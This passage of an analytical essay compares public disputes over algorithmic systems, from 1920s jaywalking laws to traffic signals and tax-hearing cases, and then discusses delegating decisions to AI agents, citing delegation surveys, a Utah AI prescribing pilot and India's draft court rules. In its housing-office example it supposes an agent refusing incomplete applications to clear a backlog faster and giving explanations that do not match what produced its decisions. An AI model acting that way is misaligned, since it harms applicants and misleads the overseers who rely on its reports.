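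In the same year, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require every car in the city to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly. Norton argues that car makers, dealers and motoring clubs learned from this scare to organise and to change people's ideas about what streets were for.

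They promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person out of place in the city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking. The national car makers' association sent newspapers blank accident report forms, decided for itself from the completed forms who was to blame, and sent its statistics back for publication.

Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. A commission dominated by car interests hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to use crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there were no signals, they could raise a hand to stop the cars. At first the police seldom made arrests, partly because a judge might have sided with the pedestrian. Instead, officers blew whistles at offenders and let bystanders laugh at them. By the following winter, a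 reporter found that pedestrians were obeying signals just as drivers did.

A national conference based its model traffic code of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles code but left out pedestrians' right to stop cars with a raised hand. Twenty-three cities outside California had adopted the model at least in part by late 1930, according to Hill (2025), in *Walk*, an interview with Norton.

Traffic signals spread during the same years. Cleveland installed the first American traffic light in 1914, and most cities had signals on fixed timings by the late 1920s, according to the Library of Congress' *Taking On Traffic* (2018). Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight* reports that a Cleveland official praised the light partly because it "largely controls pedestrians". Lights that told pedestrians when to walk were still unusual. A magazine article quoted by the Federal Highway Administration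 called them "revolutionary" when Chicago installed some in 1934.

This history supports the habit explanation, but it also shows that organised groups worked hard to create the habit. Pedestrians were the majority, and some wrote to newspapers calling for an "antiautomobile league". The motor industry had more money and a national organisation, as Olson would have expected. It could also influence newspaper coverage. When the *Chicago Tribune* refused to name any make of car in about 1910, the city's dealers withdrew their advertising until the paper gave in.

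The task also mattered. People in the 1920s were fighting over serious and obvious losses, including deaths and the right to walk in the road, rather than a few seconds of green light. Once the rules required pedestrians to wait, engineers could adjust how long they waited without reopening the dispute over that right.

Among the other cases, habit helps explain why pupils accept statistical adjustments to their grades in a normal year but rejected them in 2020, when there were no exams. It does not explain why Americans still fight over red-light cameras, which their cities have used since the 1990s, or why load balancing caused no dispute when it was new. Habits can also change. In the Netherlands, drivers had priority on most city streets in 1970, but Hill reports that by 1990 the country had removed or reversed that priority on a very large share of those streets.

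### Systems that arrived before the word "algorithm"

SCOOT, SCATS and FICO scores became routine long before Boston's parents and England's pupils protested against "algorithms". Perhaps traffic signal systems cause little dispute because they were introduced early, and the same software would meet more resistance if a city introduced it now.

The timing of these disputes gives this idea limited support. Americans fought over credit files in the 1960s, Comcast's interference in 2007 and Houston's cameras in 2010 without the word "algorithm". Boston's families accepted bus routes designed by an algorithm the same year they rejected the school hours. The word may matter more later, by giving people who already feel wronged something to blame.

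Older systems may also have escaped attention because of who adopted them. Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities*, find that officials at low levels of government often decide whether to adopt an algorithm. A police force in Durham, England, developed its own system for predicting crime, and American counties adopted different court tools before some states tried to standardise them. No senior politician has to defend such a system at the start. But Haeri and colleagues warn that if critics find faults once it is running, the political damage can be enough to end it. Surveys also link support for an algorithm to trust in the agency that runs it, so a scandal elsewhere in the agency could weaken support for a system that had not changed.

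### Who has a right to a hearing

American law gives people a better chance to contest a decision about them individually than a rule that applies to everyone. The distinction comes from two old cases about property taxes in Denver.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908) concerned a tax to pay for paving a street. The city divided the cost among the adjoining lots and invited the owners to object in writing. Several did, arguing among other things that some lots were taxed more than they gained from the paving. The city council then met without telling them and confirmed the tax. The court ruled the tax void because the council had not given the owners a hearing. Before the tax became final, they had a right to support their written objections with argument, "however brief", and if necessary with evidence.

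Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a general increase. State officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and one owner complained that it had had no chance to be heard. Justice Holmes accepted that the increase might be unjust to an owner whose property was already valued in full. But he wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice is impracticable, and "there must be a limit to individual argument in such matters". In his view, people were protected by their power over those who made the rule. He distinguished the paving case because it involved a small number of people, each "exceptionally affected" on individual grounds.

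By this reasoning, a driver who gets a camera ticket and a claimant whom MiDAS accuses of fraud are both like the owners in the paving case. A driver who waits at a red light is like the owner in the second case, because the timing plan applies to everyone who uses the junction. That driver can complain to the city council but generally has no constitutional right to a hearing about the plan.

A single system can involve both kinds of decision. A claimant may get a hearing about whether they committed fraud, while the threshold that selected them for investigation is set for all claimants. An individual hearing can therefore correct one result and leave the rule in place, as happened with appeals against Robodebt.

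Holmes's protection also works poorly if Olson is right. People who each lose a little from a general rule have no right to a hearing, and they are also the least likely to organise and put pressure on politicians. Sydney's pedestrians are in a similar political position, although different law applies to them.

The distinction has limits as an explanation. It concerns the constitutional duties of American governments, so it does not cover private companies such as Workday or a bank, and legislators can grant wider rights than the constitution requires. Courts elsewhere may also hear challenges to a general rule, as in the SyRI case. A dispute can also arise without a right to a hearing. Boston's new school hours were a general schedule for the city, and parents defeated them through the kind of political pressure Holmes had in mind.

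### How far the task shapes the politics

Someone who thinks task features decide which systems people dispute can reply that those features often have their effect through politics. When a decision names a person, a lawyer has someone to represent. The test in the two Denver cases, whether a decision affects a few people on individual grounds, is close to asking whether it has a named decision subject. The task also affects who can organise. Boston's parents could find others in the same position because the district had published a list of schools, but drivers delayed five seconds at a junction never learn who else was delayed.

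This reply is convincing for lawsuits in particular, but politics also shapes the features of the task. Women's groups and others campaigned in the 1970s for the laws that let borrowers learn why a lender refused them. Poorer drivers in San Francisco pay smaller speeding fines because California's legislators wrote the law that way. A table that lists a reason for refusal or a small fine as a feature of the task may therefore be recording the result of an earlier dispute.

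The reply also does not explain why people with similar losses get different treatment. Like Farage, Muslim charities had named accounts, visible losses and no quick remedy. The reactions differed mainly because of who they were and what evidence they had.

### Where the explanations disagree

Most of the cases fit both kinds of explanation. The comparisons below are more useful because the two predict different results.

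| Comparison | Prediction from task features | Prediction from politics | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar loss, but a better-connected victim | Similar reaction | Larger reaction | Larger reaction to Farage's account |
| Same school district and year, but one loss easier to see | Larger reaction to the visible loss | Similar reaction to both | School hours disputed, bus routes accepted |
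| Visible losses from a system that is decades old | Dispute continues | Dispute fades through habit | Exam grades quiet, cameras disputed |
| Signal timings made public | More complaints | Few more unless a group takes them up | Nobody has compared Perth with Sydney |
| New signals described as AI | Quiet, if losses stay small and hidden | Dispute, because AI is already controversial | Little reported conflict in China |

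The Boston comparison is the best evidence for the task-based explanation, and the bank accounts are the best evidence for the political one. Both have confounding differences, since the school hours could burden families more than the bus routes did, and Farage had documents that the charities lacked. The Chinese result is weak evidence for either explanation, because state and party media supplied the accounts of those signals, and critics may have good reason to keep quiet. Agenda control could explain the lack of conflict there just as well as small losses could.

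A city with a free press could run a better test when it installs AI signals. It could announce the system everywhere but put up displays at a random half of the junctions, showing how many seconds the software had added to each red light. If people object mainly because the system uses AI, complaints should be about as common at both sets of junctions. If they object because they can see how much time they have lost, most complaints should come from the junctions with displays.

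## Delegating decisions to AI agents

A traffic signal controller can change only a few settings, even if a city describes it as AI, and engineers decide beforehand what it should minimise. An AI agent works through many steps without anyone approving each one, and it has to interpret its instructions, which may be as vague as "clear the backlog". A manager who gives such an instruction remains answerable for the results but may not know which decisions the agent will make.

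### Four decisions in one inbox

A city housing office might give an agent access to its email, repair calendar and waiting list, and tell it to clear the backlog and treat people fairly. In one morning, the agent could sort 400 messages, book 30 repairs, rank 12 applicants for an empty flat and refuse one of them because her income seems to be over the limit. The features used to compare the 13 systems change at each step.

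| Step | What the person can see | Value-ladenness | Loss from an error | Time to undo it | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message | No reply | Low | A late answer | Seconds, if noticed | Spam filters |
| Booking a repair | Own date only | Medium | Days without heating | Hours or days | Traffic signals |
| Ranking applicants | Usually nothing | High | Months of waiting | Too late once someone moves in | Kidney ranking |
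| Refusing an applicant | A letter with a reason | Medium | A home | Weeks, by appeal | Welfare fraud systems |

Scheduling repairs means choosing between tenants. A plumber who visits the nearest flats first will finish more jobs in a day, but an elderly tenant across the city will wait longer for heating. Tenants can't tell who went ahead of them. Ranking applicants for flats matters far more than ordering repairs, yet the applicant in fourth place may never hear that a flat was empty, while an applicant who is refused knows at once what she has lost and which office to blame.

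The steps also affect one another. If she replies with payslips showing that her income has fallen, and the agent files her message as general correspondence, she may miss the appeal deadline. The sorting error would then make the refusal final, much as unanswered questionnaires led to findings of fraud in Michigan. If the agent gets each of the four steps right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 8 per cent of cases that go through all four will contain at least one error.

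The instruction to clear the backlog also leaves open how the agent should handle incomplete applications. It could refuse them all, which would be faster than writing to each applicant for the missing documents. The manager never chose between these options, whereas SCOOT's engineers at least wrote down what its index counts.

In some ways an agent could be easier to hold to account than older software. It can log each step, explain a refusal in plain language and reopen a case within minutes if the office allows it. But its explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and a quick reply from the same agent is not an independent review. The agent may also treat similar cases differently, which could make group lawsuits harder. Robodebt's victims could sue together because one unlawful calculation had affected them all, whereas applicants whom an agent refuses for different reasons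 may have little in common except the office's instruction to the agent.

### How much work people hand over, and who leads

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person was given one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), assuming the system could do all of it.

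Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support (1.51) had the lowest. The other six areas fell between 1.93 and 2.26. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent.

Respondents also answered a separate question about how far the AI should lead if a person and an AI did the task together. If the five answer options for each question are scored from 1 to 5, the averages are about 3.1 for how much work the AI should do and 2.7 for how far it should lead. The options had different labels, so the comparison is rough, but people seem more willing to hand over work than the lead. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

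Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while a person keeps some control, but their figures only partly support this. Respondents asked for help or collaboration in about 66 per cent of the written answers, asked the AI to do the task itself in 48 per cent, and asked for both in 26 per cent. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule in only about 9 per cent.

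Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate to it. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more automation. Concern about privacy had no detectable association with automation once the researchers accounted for the other answers. These are correlations, and the respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, and 62 per cent viewed it positively.

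Workers gave similar answers in an earlier survey by Shao and colleagues (2025), which Wheeler and colleagues summarise. It covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. The workers were describing what they wanted and the experts were describing what the work required, so the gap doesn't show that the workers had misjudged the technology. The gap has probably grown since, as agents can now do more of the work alone.

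### Where developers stop the agent

Software developers have more experience of agents than most people. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people into five levels:

- The AI has no role.
- It makes suggestions.
- It produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves it.
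- It decides and acts unless the developer objects.
- It decides and acts alone.

In 74 per cent of answers, developers would let the AI act only with approval, if at all. In another 10 per cent, they would let it act unless they objected, and in 16 per cent they would let it act alone. Developers kept the most control over mentoring, communication, planning and design, and gave up the most in testing and security checks.

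Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. When one developer felt more accountable than another by a typical amount, their odds of letting AI do so were 18 per cent lower. If 60 per cent of developers with an average sense of accountability would let the AI act, about 55 per cent of those who felt more accountable by that amount would. One developer explained that approving a change to the code "puts my name on it".

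The effect was modest and appeared at only one boundary. Feeling accountable did not predict how much autonomy developers accepted overall, or whether they would let AI decide without their approval. At that boundary, developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to delegate, and those who found it mentally demanding were more willing. Together, the factors in the main model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in answers, while differences between developers that the survey did not measure accounted for much more. The survey also cannot show that accountability caused the reluctance.

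If housing staff behave the same way, an official who must defend refusals before a tribunal may keep writing them personally and let the agent sort the mail. But an overworked official may hand over the most demanding files, where mistakes are often hardest to spot.

### How trust spreads from one task to another

A manager who has watched an agent sort mail for months has learned little about how well it ranks applicants. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people judge an AI's ability separately for each task. They gave 240 Americans ten questions in each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 per cent of the time on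 grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. Their estimates carried over between tasks, even though the tasks were unrelated, so someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational. That may be too strict, since a system that does one task well may be more likely to do another well.

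People also learned slowly. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a belief on new evidence, an estimate should change after each answer by:

(f − m) / (n + t)

Here m is the current estimate, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far. The starting belief counts as much as n earlier answers. Someone who starts at 60 per cent with n = 9 and then sees a wrong answer should drop by 0.6/10, to 54 per cent. Participants typically moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave this person at about 57 per cent.

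People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability. So a manager in the housing office who saw the agent sort well might let it rank applicants too. The manager would learn even more slowly than Biswas and colleagues' participants, because nobody reveals the correct ranking afterwards, and people may disagree about what it is.

### An agent that speaks for a patient

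In advance care planning, people record what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an agent that might one day speak for them. Participants entered their priorities, then read five scenarios about a worsening illness. In each scenario, they chose whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons.

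Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87 per cent), but its recommendation had matched their own earlier choice in only 56 (75 per cent). In the other nine cases of agreement, they had first chosen the opposite and agreed after reading the agent's reasoning. They may have come to understand their own wishes better, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. Either way, the agent helped produce the agreement that seemed to show how well it represented them.

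Participants imagined that such an agent could help people clarify their wishes, teach them through scenarios, defend their wishes in a family argument, or make the decision with a person's approval. A patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot correct the agent, so any challenge would have to come from relatives or doctors. Human proxies also misjudge patients' wishes, about a third of the time in research cited by Sim and colleagues.

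### People who never agreed to the agent

Most of these studies asked people which decisions they would delegate to AI, not how they would feel about AI making decisions that affect them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closest to testing whether people are more reluctant to delegate when a decision affects someone else. They showed 121 people in the United States and Britain how three AI advisers answered everyday dilemmas, then asked which of the advisers, if any, the participants would use for new tasks.

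Participants rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act for them. The tasks were the same, so the difference came from whether the adviser would advise or act. It mattered little whom the task affected, as participants refused to let any adviser act in 37 per cent of choices about personal matters, such as an apology, and in 40 per cent of choices about screening job candidates, moderating content or dividing a charitable donation.

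Park and colleagues used only three tasks of each kind, so they could easily have missed a real difference. But Wheeler and colleagues also found no link between how much people wanted a task automated and how much it affected others they cared about. Delegators may therefore give little extra attention to the interests of third parties, who have not agreed to anything.

Consent is a reasonable basis for delegation when the user bears the consequences, as when someone lets an agent book their holiday. A housing manager who lets an agent refuse applications saves time, but the applicants bear most of the risk. The office could ask applicants to consent to the agent deciding their case, but their consent would mean little if the alternative were to wait three months longer for a person to decide.

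### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health begin a pilot in which AI issues new acne prescriptions. The software evaluates a patient's symptoms without an in-person visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

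Physicians' control decreases in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

These stages can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no such mistakes among the first 100 patients and an 8 per cent chance of none among the first 500. Once a physician checks decisions only afterwards, a patient may have started the treatment before anyone notices a mistake.

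The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's pilot to 12 months and to the services in the company's approved proposal. The state does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical, physical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it may not sell patients' data.

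If disputes depend on features of the task, this prescribing pilot should cause few. The patient chooses the service, sees the prescription, and can stop the treatment or visit a doctor. Physicians will usually agree on whether a prescription was wrong. Staged review would be less convincing for a housing list, because a reviewer who approves 500 rankings may just have the same priorities as the agent.

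### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court has proposed much tighter limits on AI use in the country's courts and tribunals. It published its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* as a draft on 3 June and later gave the public until 15 July to comment. The newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November.

Under the Supreme Court's draft rules, AI may only assist, and judges alone decide questions of law, fact and justice. The Pioneer's *Supreme Court releases draft AI rules* (2026) reports that courts could not use AI to deliver judgments, choose sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* adds that they could not use it to predict bail outcomes. An official who makes a clearly wrong or harmful decision with AI's help could not escape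 responsibility by blaming an opaque system or a falsehood it generated.

According to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, the draft continues the court's effort to bring AI into its registry, the office that handles filings and schedules. Officials would normally have to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but they could skip this for a purely administrative tool that the court's AI office had certified as reliable.

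Much therefore depends on what counts as administrative. The draft counts scheduling and checking filings for defects as administrative. Suppose a scheduling tool gives one person in jail a bail hearing on Monday and another a hearing two weeks later. The tool makes no prediction about bail, but the second person stays in jail that much longer. Similarly, a tool that returns a faulty petition just before a deadline could end someone's case. The draft requires every use of AI to respect due process, which might give these people grounds for a complaint if they found out what had happened.

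*Supreme Court AI rules* (Sahdev, 2026) accuses India of hypocrisy for keeping risk scores out of court while companies use similar software to reject job applicants and borrowers. The court's regulations cover only courts, so they could not have dealt with those companies. But the complaint identifies a gap, since a refused borrower may need a human explanation as much as a defendant does.

Utah accepts an AI decision on prescriptions, but India's Supreme Court would not accept one on bail, even though both concern a named person. One difference is that the patient can leave, whereas a defendant has to accept the court's decision or appeal. Judges also regard deciding a case as their own role. Justice N. V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court said in September that AI could help reveal patterns across hundreds of cases but "cannot be the decision-maker", as IANS reports in *AI can assist justice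 delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

### Predictions that could fail

If lessons from older systems apply to agents, disputes should arise mostly where an agent visibly refuses or ranks named people. The better test is complaints per decision, not total complaints, because agents will sort far more messages than they refuse applicants. For example, if a housing agent sorted 100,000 messages and refused 500 people in a year, and sorting and refusals each led to 25 formal complaints, a refusal would be 200 times as likely to cause one. The prediction is wrong if the complaint rates are similar, or if public campaigns form mainly over sorting and scheduling.

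Rankings allow a clearer test of whether visibility leads to complaints. If it does, applicants should complain little while they cannot see their place on the list, and much more once the office publishes it or a reporter shows that someone skipped a named family. A city could test this by publishing the list in half of its districts, chosen at random. If complaints rose no faster there than in the other districts, visibility would matter less than the older cases suggest.

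Human approval of an AI agent's decisions should reduce disputes only if reviewers change some of those decisions. To test this, a city could randomly assign the agent's refusals either to staff who simply sign them or to staff with the time and authority to reopen the file. Surveys suggest that the public would prefer either arrangement to having no reviewer, but appeals should fall more when staff can correct mistakes before the refusal letter goes out. If appeals fall just as much when staff approve nearly everything, human approval reduces disputes more by reassuring people than by correcting mistakes.

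A dispute over one task may end an agent's other work. Boston kept its bus-routing software after parents defeated the new school hours, but people may see a housing agent that handles both refusals and repair bookings as a single system. If the refusals cause a scandal, the office may switch off the repair bookings too, even if tenants like them. This prediction would be wrong if offices usually remove the disputed task and keep the rest.

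### Why the older cases may mislead

Biswas and colleagues' results make it hard to predict reactions task by task. If beliefs about accuracy spill over from one task to another, a serious mistake in a refusal could make staff distrust the agent's sorting, and good sorting could make them accept poor refusals. People who object to AI on principle may not distinguish between its tasks.

Spillover should matter less to the people an agent decides about. A manager sees the agent do many kinds of work, but a refused applicant may see only one letter. To her, a refusal by an agent could look much like one by older software, so the earlier cases are probably a better guide to her reaction than to the manager's. She may still have read about mistakes the agent made elsewhere, particularly if hundreds of offices use it.

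An agent's role can also change too quickly for these comparisons to hold. SCOOT and credit scores did much the same job for decades, which gave people time to get used to them and regulators a stable system to examine. But a manager can give an agent a new power with a one-sentence instruction. An office might introduce an agent to sort mail, with no public debate, and be using it to refuse applicants by the end of the month. People would not learn of the change from a public register that still listed the agent as a mail-sorting tool.

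Agents may also increase the number of complaints. Many people don't complain about small losses because it takes more effort than the loss is worth. A tenant's agent could find the repair policy, request the records and draft an appeal in minutes. Scheduling decisions that now draw few complaints might then draw thousands, much as credit-repair companies already send disputes to credit bureaus in bulk. The housing office would probably use its own agent to answer them.
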